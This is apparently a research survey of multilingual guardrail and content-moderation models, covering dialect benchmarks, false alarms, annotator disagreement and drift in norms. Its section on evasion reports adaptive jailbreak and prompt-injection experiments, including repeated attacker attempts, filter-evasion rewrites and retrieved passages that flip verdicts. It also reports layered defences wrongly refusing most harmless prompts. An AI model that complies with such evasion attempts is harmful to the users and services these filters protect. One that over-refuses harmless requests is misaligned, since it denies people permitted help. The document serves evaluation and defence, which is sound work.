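| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| DuoGuard (0.5B) | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
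| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

The other five averaged 69.5 (Google Cloud Model Armor), 66.2 (Azure), 51.6 (the smallest PolyGuard), 51.1 (OpenAI) and 31.7 (ShieldGemma) over the four languages.

Because 76.6% of the items are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than the average of any system in the test. A filter can therefore gain points by flagging texts it doesn't understand. That could be why Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil, the language with the worst translations, but F1 alone isn't enough to tell. The scores also don't estimate live error rates, because the team chose some items for their difficulty and the share of unsafe texts is far higher than it would be in a game or on a social network.

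Very low scores are easier to interpret because, with so many unsafe items, an F1 near 1 out of 100 means that the system flagged almost none of them. AWS, Perspective and WildGuard practically stopped working in Tamil. Poor translation may have contributed, but Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard still flagged most of the same unsafe texts.

Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3 on RabakBench with its 86.1 on English benchmarks. Most of the drop comes from the translated texts, since WildGuard scored 78.9 on Singlish, but DuoGuard did badly on both Singlish and the translated texts.

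Differences in policy account for some of the low scores. On Singlish insults, the two Llama Guard models and PolyGuard had F1 scores between 1 and 4, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 68. The nearest category in the Llama Guard and PolyGuard policies is defamation, which doesn't cover calling someone stupid, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's categories as its policy. Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode, which helps on a test set with so few safe items.

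Small differences between systems mean little. The published 95% interval for AWS on Singlish is 66.42 to 66.58, which is far too narrow for 1,341 items, because sampling error alone should give a margin of two or three points either way. Qwen3Guard's 0.6-point lead over gpt-oss-safeguard in the overall average is therefore no reason to prefer it.

### False alarms on innocent dialect

Filters can block dialect speakers' harmless messages as well as let harmful ones reach them. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", which refers to Singapore's metro. They say human annotators recognise it as a common expression of frustration, while most filters flag it as serious self-harm.

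However, the benchmark's own labelling instructions list "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts, so a filter that passed a similar text might score lower for making the judgement the researchers recommend. Deciding whether someone is joking about exams may require knowing the person or reading the rest of the conversation, and even Singlish speakers could disagree.

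Apart from such examples, there is little evidence on false alarms. RabakBench's main results are F1 scores, without separate false positive rates. In BanglaShield, the six general models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of safe prompts in Bangla script. However, 576 of the 698 safe prompts are product complaints that the researchers turned into customer-service requests with fixed templates. Such requests are much easier to recognise as safe than game chat, where players often talk about killing.

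### Remedies

Training on the written forms that people use is the most promising remedy. Kabir and colleagues trained their small BanglaShield classifier on 7,172 prompts, each in all three forms, and it missed no more than 1% of unsafe test prompts in any form. That result is probably too optimistic for live use, because the training and test prompts come from the same six sources and many safe prompts are templated complaints that are easy to recognise. Still, the classifier did almost as well on romanised prompts as on Bangla script, so a filter doesn't have to be large to handle both.

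Romanised training data can also make a model worse if it replaces text in the native script. Mazumder and colleagues examined a version of XLM-R that had been trained further on romanised Hinglish. It became better at matching English with Hinglish, but its accuracy at matching English with Devanagari Hindi fell from 57% to 21%. A version also trained on Devanagari reached 84%. The researchers' own method trains a model to represent English, Hindi and Hinglish versions of a sentence similarly. For hate-speech detection, it modestly raised XLM-R's score for consistency across languages, from 0.63 to 0.67.

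Teams without code-mixed data can train a partly effective classifier on monolingual data. Mazumder and Anil cite a hate-speech classifier that reached an F1 of 0.60 on Hinglish after training only on Hindi and English, and 0.63 with Hinglish examples added. They also cite work in which natural code-mixed text improved models more than synthetic text did.

Another approach is to convert romanised text back to its native script before classification. In Kabir and colleagues' test, a perfect conversion would cut IndicGuard's misses from 62.9% to 30.3%, but raise Llama Guard 3's from 51.8% to 57.3%. Real conversion software makes mistakes. In the player's message, it would have to identify "is" as Hindi and "boss" as English. Mazumder and Anil report that sentiment analysis of Arabic converted automatically from Latin letters reached an F1 of 76%, close to the 78% with manual conversion, but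 sentiment analysis is a different task from detecting threats.

Translating everything into English lets a service use an English filter, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Mazumder and Anil found that script conversion worked better than translation for question answering, while translation helped with sentiment analysis, and no study explains when to use each. In the PLACES comparison, translation made ShieldGemma flag some prompts it had passed and pass others it had flagged. Even an accurate translation can mislead a filter that lacks context. "I just can't manage to kill this boss" is harmless in a game, but the filter might treat it as a threat against an employer.

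Specialising a model for a region isn't enough by itself. IndicGuard had the highest miss rate of the three guardrail models on romanised Bangla. TigerLLM, a general model specialised in Bangla, missed 47.6% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 67.4% in Latin letters. Chua and colleagues recommend training on local data or adding components that use local context. But none of the 13 systems in their final test was built for Singapore, so RabakBench's published scores don't show how much a local model would help.

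## Tests with users who try to evade the filter

Most people who type in Hinglish or Singlish aren't trying to evade a filter, but some users are. When the filter blocks their message, they can change it and try again. A fixed test set doesn't reproduce this, because each text is tested only once and blocked texts aren't rewritten.

A filter that stops most attempts can still fail against a persistent user. If 5% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

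1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

### One attempt and ten

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared the two kinds of test on two small chatbot models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark and sent each one once, in fixed wording. Then a third language model played the attacker, with up to ten attempts per request. The defences were instructions added to the chatbot's prompt rather than guardrail models. In the strongest version, the chatbot also reviewed its own answer before releasing it. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer:

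| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Both, plus a review of the answer | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, the reminder and the marking performed about equally well against the fixed prompts. After ten attempts, the marking let through almost twice as many requests as the reminder, so a developer relying on the fixed test could easily have picked the worse defence.

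Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from studying the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that read the replies beat the strongest defence on 48, and one that learned only that it had failed beat it on 41. This difference could be due to chance. Telling users less about why the filter blocked them would therefore probably not help much.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a gap of similar size in a related test, which used instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. Averaged over several defences on one model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

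### Why attempts are not independent

The strongest defence on Qwen let through 9.7% of fixed prompts. If attempts were independent, it would fail on about 64% of requests after ten attempts, but the measured figure was 45%. On Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, but the measured figure was 11.7%.

The formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but at least one of 20 attempts would succeed for only 44% of requests instead of 64%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small chatbot model with 100 harmful requests under several defences. They estimate that differences between requests account for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeds.

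Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because a wording that has worked once will probably work again on the same filter, and other users can copy it. It may not work on a different model, though. Only 7% of the attacks that succeeded against a defended Qwen model also succeeded when Bayoumi and colleagues tried them once on Llama with the same defence.

The attackers in these experiments faced no penalty for failed attempts, but a live service can impose one. A rate limit, which caps the number of messages a user can send in a given time, slows a persistent user down but doesn't change the odds of each attempt. Suspending an account after three blocked messages is more effective because it limits how many times the user can fail. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of a success before suspension is 14%, though the user can raise it by opening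 another account. Neither measure stops someone from experimenting on their own copy of an openly released guardrail model.

Suspensions also affect innocent players. A player who sends 200 harmless messages a week through a filter with a false positive rate of 1% has about a one in three chance of being wrongly flagged at least three times that week. The risk is higher for players whose dialect the filter misclassifies. Several close variants of one blocked message are probably better evidence of evasion than the number of flags.

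An account's history also changes what a score means. In traffic where 1% of messages are unsafe, a score of 0.90 means only about an 8% chance of a violation. If the message comes from a group of accounts whose messages are unsafe 20% of the time, the same score means about a 69% chance. The game studio could therefore use a lower threshold for such accounts without changing it for everyone else.

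### Coded language, harmful requests and false reports

A player who disguises an insult still needs other players to understand it, which limits how far the disguise can go and lets moderators who know the community learn the code. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a content safety model, accounts for this limit in its tests. It uses Macro F1 for ordinary texts and a separate score for disguised ones, based on whether the rewording got past the model and kept the harmful meaning. A test that ignored meaning would count a harmless rewrite as a successful evasion.

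A request for harmful output from a chatbot doesn't have to be understandable to a human. As with the romanised Bangla prompts, though, it succeeds only if it passes the input filter, the chatbot complies, and any filter on the responses lets the answer through.

People who abuse reporting tools try to cause the opposite mistake by reporting harmless posts so that the filter or a moderator will remove them or punish whoever wrote them. PolyGuardPrompts and BabelSafe contain texts and labels but no user reports, so a good score on either is no evidence that a service can resist false reports.

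Repeated attempts can also work for someone who reports a player's harmless messages to get that player punished. Suppose the studio runs its filter on every reported message and treats a flag as confirmation. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, the filter has a 92% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 500 harmless messages, so anyone who reported all 500 would probably get the player punished. The studio can reduce this risk by having a moderator read the message in context before acting, and by giving less weight to reports from accounts whose past reports were unfounded. But review takes time, so real threats would stay up longer, and a moderator who can't read Hindi may rely on the number of reports instead.

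### BabelSafe's adversarial prompts

BabelSafe includes a set of adversarial prompts, which Zhao and colleagues made by altering its "refined" unsafe prompts to get past filters. They tuned the alterations against one small PolyGuard model, then gave the same fixed texts to every model. All the texts are unsafe, so accuracy is simply the share that a model catches. It ranged from 0 to 0.92, but the low scores look different next to each model's results on the refined prompts:

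| Model | Refined prompts caught | Adversarial prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 4% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3% | 5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 21% | 8% |
| CultureGuard model (8B) | 14% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 72% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 47% | 44% |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 57% | 52% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 97% | 92% |

Most models with very low scores already missed nearly everything before the alterations, largely because their policies don't cover BabelSafe's rules. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of how well they resist evasion. The clearest losses were in gpt-oss-safeguard, which fell by 29 points, and PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger relative of the model used to tune the alterations.

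The small Llama Guard 3 appears to do slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it flags safe texts about as often as unsafe ones, including 45% of the safe refined prompts.

BabelGuard-7B again benefits from having trained on BabelSafe. On the held-out rules, its earlier version caught 70% of the adversarial prompts when it received the relevant rule and 48% when it didn't. Even these figures come from fixed prompts tuned against a different model, so an attacker who could keep trying against BabelGuard itself would probably evade it more often.

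### Languages with little training data

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks succeed more often in languages with little training data, and most of it concerns chatbots' own refusals. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by government AI institutes of two openly available models in ten languages. Of the five kinds of harm tested, the models were weakest on 251 prompts that tried to override their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of these prompts. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The results come from a single run per language.

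*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* analyses 1.9 million chatbot responses and finds that the effect of language on safety differs between model families. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, whereas Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Responses to the same prompt also varied more in languages with less data, so a user who gets a refusal in one of those languages has more reason to try again.

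According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the chatbot, the classifiers around it or both. The brief recommends testing the chatbot and classifiers separately and having native speakers run the adversarial tests. BabelSafe could have helped answer the question for classifiers, but Zhao and colleagues exclude its adversarial prompts from their results by language.

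### Verdicts that change without an attacker

A filter's decision can change even when nobody is trying to influence it. Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects five models used as guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two general models from OpenAI. They ran 6,795 harmful English queries through each model, first alone and then with five ordinary Wikipedia passages.

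The passages changed 3% to 24% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and 10.9% on average. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about 90% of its changes were from right to wrong, so it missed roughly 19 more harmful queries in every hundred. A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect.

On 1,569 safe queries, most changes corrected false alarms. Encyclopaedia text seems to push the models towards "safe" whatever the query, which also makes them miss harmful ones. Two simple remedies failed to solve the problem. More reasoning lowered the rate of changes by only about half a percentage point in the one model with usable results. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in three of the five models but raised the share that were for the worse in four.

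A service can avoid the problem by having its input filter check only the user's text, but the filter would then miss anything harmful in the documents. The studio faces a similar choice about whether its filter should read earlier chat messages for context. Those messages could help the filter recognise a joke, but might also change its verdicts for no good reason. She et al. didn't test chat logs, so the studio would have to compare verdicts with and without the earlier messages.

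### What stronger defences cost

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an "always-on" red-teaming programme, in which developers continually attack their own filter to generate new training examples. The paper's headline scores come from seven fixed benchmarks, so they don't show how much the programme helps against users who adapt. Cost needn't prevent smaller teams from running adaptive tests. Bayoumi and colleagues completed their eight full runs in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, and used a second machine to judge the answers.

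Retraining works only to the extent that the new examples cover the evasion methods users will try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* finds that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. A version of BabelGuard-1.5B trained only on BabelSafe showed a similar weakness, catching 89% of the refined prompts but only 52% of the adversarial ones.

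Adding layers of defence helps if they catch different things. In the Qwen experiment, reviewing the answer cut the success rate of fixed prompts from 18.3% to 9.7%. But Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of defences, and none did better than the stronger of the two alone. Their full stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the layers' separate results. Its most effective layer, an eight-billion-parameter guardrail model, cut one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but another attacker still succeeded 19% of the time.

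Layers can also fail because of how they are connected. In an early design by Bayoumi and colleagues, a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The studio's plan to allow every message scored under 0.4 has the same weakness, because a harmful message that scores low would skip any later checks.

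Stricter defences usually produce more false positives. The strongest defence in the Bayoumi experiment raised wrong refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These rates are for 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Most of the wrong refusals came from the added instructions rather than the review of the answer, which suggests that a different combination could cause fewer of them.

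If 1% of the studio's messages are unsafe, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% would add 4,950 wrong flags per million messages. The increase would affect all its players, even if only a few dozen were trying to evade the filter.

### What a red-team exercise can prove

A single confirmed success in a red-team exercise proves that the version tested has a weakness, but not how often people use it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a challenge in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got chatbots to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The participants were looking for stereotypes, so the total depends on their skill and the time they had. A company can't use it to estimate how many of its users see a stereotype in a normal week.

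A filter that blocks every attempt in a test may still let some through in deployment. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of evading the filter at least once. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of attempt that the team didn't think of.

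The studio could save its red team's successful attempts and rerun them after each update to check that known weaknesses stay fixed. It would need moderators to read a random sample of the messages the filter allowed to estimate how often players get past it.

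## Studies of how norms differ between communities and change over time

Moderators who check a sample of messages for violations a filter missed won't always agree on which ones break the rules, and they might judge the same messages differently two years later. A guardrail model trained on their labels learns one answer for each message, so its developers have to decide whose answer to use and how long to rely on it.

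### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged 1,580 English social media posts. Five people in each country labelled every post as hate speech or not, and the majority verdict became that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

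Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. When the researchers ignored country and drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, the groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with about 21% for two countries. Culture matters more for some pairs of countries than these averages suggest. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, far more than chance would explain.

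Local raters aren't always the strictest. One Singaporean post complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and British raters called it hate speech, but most Singaporean raters didn't.

Larger surveys also find regional differences. For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment had at least three raters from each of eight regions. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier raters tended to disagree about them, and another 40% because they mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation. People would probably disagree less about ordinary chat. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that differences between regions remain after accounting for age, gender and socio-economic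 status. Three pairs of regions did not differ significantly, one of them being Western Europe and North America.

Some apparent differences in values could be differences in understanding. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. All the raters had reported good English. Still, it would be odd if native speakers understood the comments least, so some of the other raters may have guessed instead of saying they didn't understand.

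Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, combined evidence from eight datasets of posts, chatbot conversations and generated images. They grouped countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. In six of the eight datasets, adding a rater's cultural group to their age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions of their ratings. Averaged over all eight datasets, cultural group explained only another 4.6% of the variation between raters, so a person's country is a poor guide to their individual judgement.

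The same paper estimates how many harmful items a culturally narrow panel would miss. In most of the datasets, there was exactly one of up to four broad cultural groups that would probably call the item unsafe for about 10% of items. Under a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%. The 10% is a share of all items rather than of unsafe ones, although Saakyan and colleagues describe it as a false negative rate. On rating scales, they usually counted anything above "completely safe" as unsafe. Chance would also produce some of these disagreements between groups even if the cultures didn't differ.

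### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

People can disagree because someone made a mistake, because the rule is unclear, or because they want different rules. The Hinglish threat to kill a developer if the server goes down again could lead to all three kinds of disagreement. A moderator who relies on a literal translation and sees a death threat has made a mistake. If the policy doesn't mention exaggerated threats, two moderators who understand the joke may still have to guess what the policy requires. Even if the policy is clear, they may disagree about whether a developer should have to put up with such jokes.

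Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for all three causes in 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a short list of readable rules to each rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough, so the policy's owner has to decide.

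The paper's examples of different values are less clear-cut. In one, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, and older raters tended to accept it. But the paper elsewhere treats changing the subject as a gap in the policy, so a clearer rule might have removed the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurry. One way to find it is to clarify the rule, explain any unfamiliar words and ask people again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values.

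Most datasets skip this step and use the majority label. A 3–2 vote then looks the same as a 5–0 vote, and a minority's consistent objections disappear. Suppose 20% of the game studio's players would find a message threatening. If the studio asks five players at random, the chance that at least three of them call it unsafe is only about 6%. The label will almost always be "safe", and a filter trained on it won't learn that a fifth of players object.

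Majority labels can also make a filter too strict. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people rate generated images, describes an image whose prompt invoked the n-word. All the Black annotators labelled it safe and all the others labelled it unsafe, so the majority label would depend on how many of the annotators were Black.

Some newer datasets keep more of this information. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, adds a "sensitive" label, which also covers cases without a majority. Agreement on this label is predictably low. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), raters judge chatbot responses twice, once for safety under local law and social conditions and once for cultural appropriateness, so a rude answer doesn't have to count as dangerous. Local raters still disagree under both approaches. In *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a filter for Arabic chatbots,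 annotators agreed only moderately about cultural fit. Some of the widest splits were over factual questions on sensitive topics, such as Western laws on LGBTQ+ people.

### UbuntuGuard: local rules in African languages

A policy-conditioned guardrail could in principle apply a different policy in each community. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this for chatbots in ten African languages.

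The test material comes from a Google-led project in which 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote queries about sensitive subjects in six African countries. One query concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them. GPT-5 turned each query and its context into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one of them. The researchers translated the rules and conversations with Google Translate and discarded pairs with low scores on an automatic quality check. The final test set has 2,307 items in the African languages, from 39 in Nyanja to 435 in Swahili.

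They ran 15 models with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the policy translated. They didn't test a translated policy with an English conversation. These are the F1 scores of nine of the models:

| Model | Both in English | Local conversation, English policy | Both in local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.1 (32B) | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
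| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard model (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

A general language model, rather than a guardrail model, had the best English score, 98.56. Its score fell by almost 18 points when the conversation was in an African language, and by another 7.6 when the policy was also in an African language. The seven general models tested averaged 97.5 in English, 79.9 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 73.1 when both were, so most of the loss came from the language of the conversation.

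The scores are worse than they look, because a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. The researchers generated a compliant and a violating version of each conversation, so about half the items should be unsafe. When everything was in the local language, the CultureGuard model did no better than that baseline, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse. As on BabelSafe, the low English scores of Llama Guard 3 and some other fixed-taxonomy models probably reflect a mismatch between their policies and the benchmark's.

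Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training in English made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard less flexible. That may be part of the reason, but the ordinary version of gpt-oss shows a similar pattern without the safeguard training. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 64.6 with everything translated, compared with 75.4 for the 20-billion-parameter model. The bigger model therefore isn't necessarily the safer choice for deployment in Hausa or Zulu.

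Translation errors could explain part of the drop. Before filtering, the Igbo policies had an average quality score of 43%, compared with 92% for the Igbo conversations. Human checks covered four languages, with one native speaker reading 20 pairs in each. The near-perfect English scores may also be inflated, because language models wrote the violations and may have made them easy for other language models to spot.

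For now, a service with African users should probably keep its policy in English, even if the messages are in Yoruba or Swahili. All seven models that scored above 80 with an English policy did worse when the researchers translated the policy. But four others, including DynaGuard, improved, so the service should test both versions.

UbuntuGuard measures how well a model applies a given rule, not whether people in Ghana or Kenya agree with the rule. Experts chose the problems, and GPT-5 wrote the rules.

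### Words, topics and rules all change

A filter that suits its community at launch can become outdated because words may take on new meanings. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the British example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that is now also a political insult. A word can also stop being an insult among some speakers, as when members of a group reclaim a slur as a friendly greeting.

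Topics can change while words and rules stay the same. Before an election, players may start arguing about candidates and parties that hardly appear in the filter's training data. The filter may miss threats against candidates if it learned to recognise threats mainly in quarrels about games.

Finally, the definition of unsafe content can change. In January 2025, Meta revised its hateful conduct rules to allow users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill, which it had previously prohibited. This made old labels for such posts wrong, whereas an election leaves most old labels correct but makes them less representative of current posts.

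### How quickly filters age

According to *HALTT* (2026), which presents a historical dictionary of hateful terms, earlier studies consistently found that hate speech classifiers performed much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. The size of the drop and the quality of the evidence vary a lot across recent experiments.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments, and tested it on later ones. It caught 84.5% of the toxic comments without an update and 87.8% after one. They also trained a classifier on one source and tested it on another, DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The update raised the share it caught from 71.1% to 85.2%. The change of source seems to have caused more misses than the passage of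 time, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

The largest drop in performance was on posts older than the training data. *ParsHate* (2026) reports that a Persian hate speech model trained on recent posts had a Macro F1 above 88 on posts from 2020–2022, but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on posts from 2013–2015. Training on all the years together gave more stable results. The gap of more than 20 points over five years or more shows how much online language can change, but a filter won't necessarily lose as much on future posts as it does on old ones.

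Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts, and most of the other models also declined. The researchers attribute this to models relying on older meanings of words.

But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample. One of the models labelled every post as non-hateful, so the share of hateful posts can be calculated from its F1 on the non-hateful class. That share was about 50% in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Given these shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in prevalence alone would have reduced its F1 on the hateful class to about 0.63. Roughly four fifths of the drop therefore came from the change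 in prevalence, not from changes in language.

The paper also reports that models' rankings on ordinary benchmarks didn't match their rankings on the tests of language change. The correlations were mostly negative, but all eight 90% intervals included zero, so a weak positive relationship is still possible.

None of these experiments shows how often to update a multilingual guardrail model. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that gradually got worse without retraining and recovered after each quarterly retraining. But that classifier predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, where nobody was trying to evade it. Updates might need to be more frequent for a game with new slang every month and less frequent for a formal customer-service channel.

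### What a new policy can fix

If the rules change and the model already understands the texts, editing the policy may be enough. The studio could add a sentence allowing exaggerated threats about server trouble unless they name a real person, and a policy-conditioned guardrail could apply it the same day. The BabelGuard experiment on rules new to the model supports this, since supplying the relevant rule raised F1 by 13 points on refined prompts.

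The new rule has to be specific. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether posts were hateful "in Singapore", and its agreement with Singaporean labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Naming other countries didn't help much either. This was a 2023 model, and newer ones may do better, but a country's name doesn't specify what the rule prohibits, so the studio would have to write down what Singaporean players object to.

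Another way to change a rule is to give examples. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) compares each new text with a library of past cases. When the policy changes, moderators update the library instead of the models, though someone still has to decide the new cases. This approach suits rules that are easier to illustrate than to define, such as when teasing becomes harassment.

Neither method helps if the model misinterprets the text. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use. For example, "Android" can mean a person of low status, as opposed to someone with an iPhone. A rule against insulting people for being poor already covers this use, so rewriting the rule wouldn't improve detection.

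The researchers divided the terms by whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small general language model, knew them. The table shows the percentage of toxic sentences that each system caught:

| System | Terms known to Qwen2.5-7B | Terms unknown to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Alibaba's moderation of user content | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 92.1 | 91.5 |
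| Qwen2.5-7B trained to use web search | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of the toxic sentences overall. Baidu's service caught none, but it also caught no ordinary toxic text in the same study, so new words were not its main problem. Training Qwen2.5-7B to look up unfamiliar terms raised its detection of unknown ones from 52% to 94%. Based on the published rates, it wrongly flagged only about two of the 134 harmless sentences. Gemini did almost as well without searching, probably because it is larger and newer.

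The finding on web search may be too optimistic because Cui and colleagues used Google results to decide which terms were toxic, so every toxic term in the test had a searchable explanation. An insult that players invented last week in one game's chat would not have one. Searching also takes time, which is a problem for live chat.

An unfamiliar way of writing can have the same effect as an unfamiliar word. *TWGuard* (2026) examines harmful texts that Llama Guard 3 missed in Taiwanese Chinese. About 69% used a gossip-style question format from local internet forums, and many contained slang or altered spellings. The studio could add a glossary of such expressions to its policy, which would probably help, but only with expressions that someone has already noticed.

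### Relabelling and local advisers

Detecting a change requires new labels. Suppose the studio labels 2,000 messages this year. Next year, moderators could relabel those messages without seeing the old labels, and label 2,000 new ones. If many of the new labels on the old messages differ from the original ones, the rules or the community's norms have probably changed. If most of them match but the filter does worse on the new messages, the likely cause is new words or topics.

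Some labels will change by chance, as the random panels in the five-country study show, so the studio should relabel part of the sample within a few weeks to learn how often its moderators contradict one another when nothing has changed. It should also compare recall and false positive rates rather than F1, because F1 depends on prevalence, which may have changed too.

DriftGuard helps decide when to update between these checks. It monitors several signals, including the wording of comments, the model's uncertainty and the share of harmful comments it misses, and starts an update if any of them passes a limit. In each update, 60% of the new examples are harmful texts that the model tends to miss, 25% are harmless ones it tends to flag, and the rest are uncertain cases. But the researchers had the correct labels for all the comments. In live use, the studio doesn't know how many harmful comments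 the model misses, and Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes.

Local advisers can explain what moderators and models don't understand, such as a new insult or a familiar joke. They are less able to speak for local values, because people in the same country disagree about them. In the study of five English-speaking countries, agreement among raters was lowest in Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. One adviser could tell the studio what a Singlish phrase means, but the studio would need to ask many more people to learn whether Singaporeans find it acceptable.

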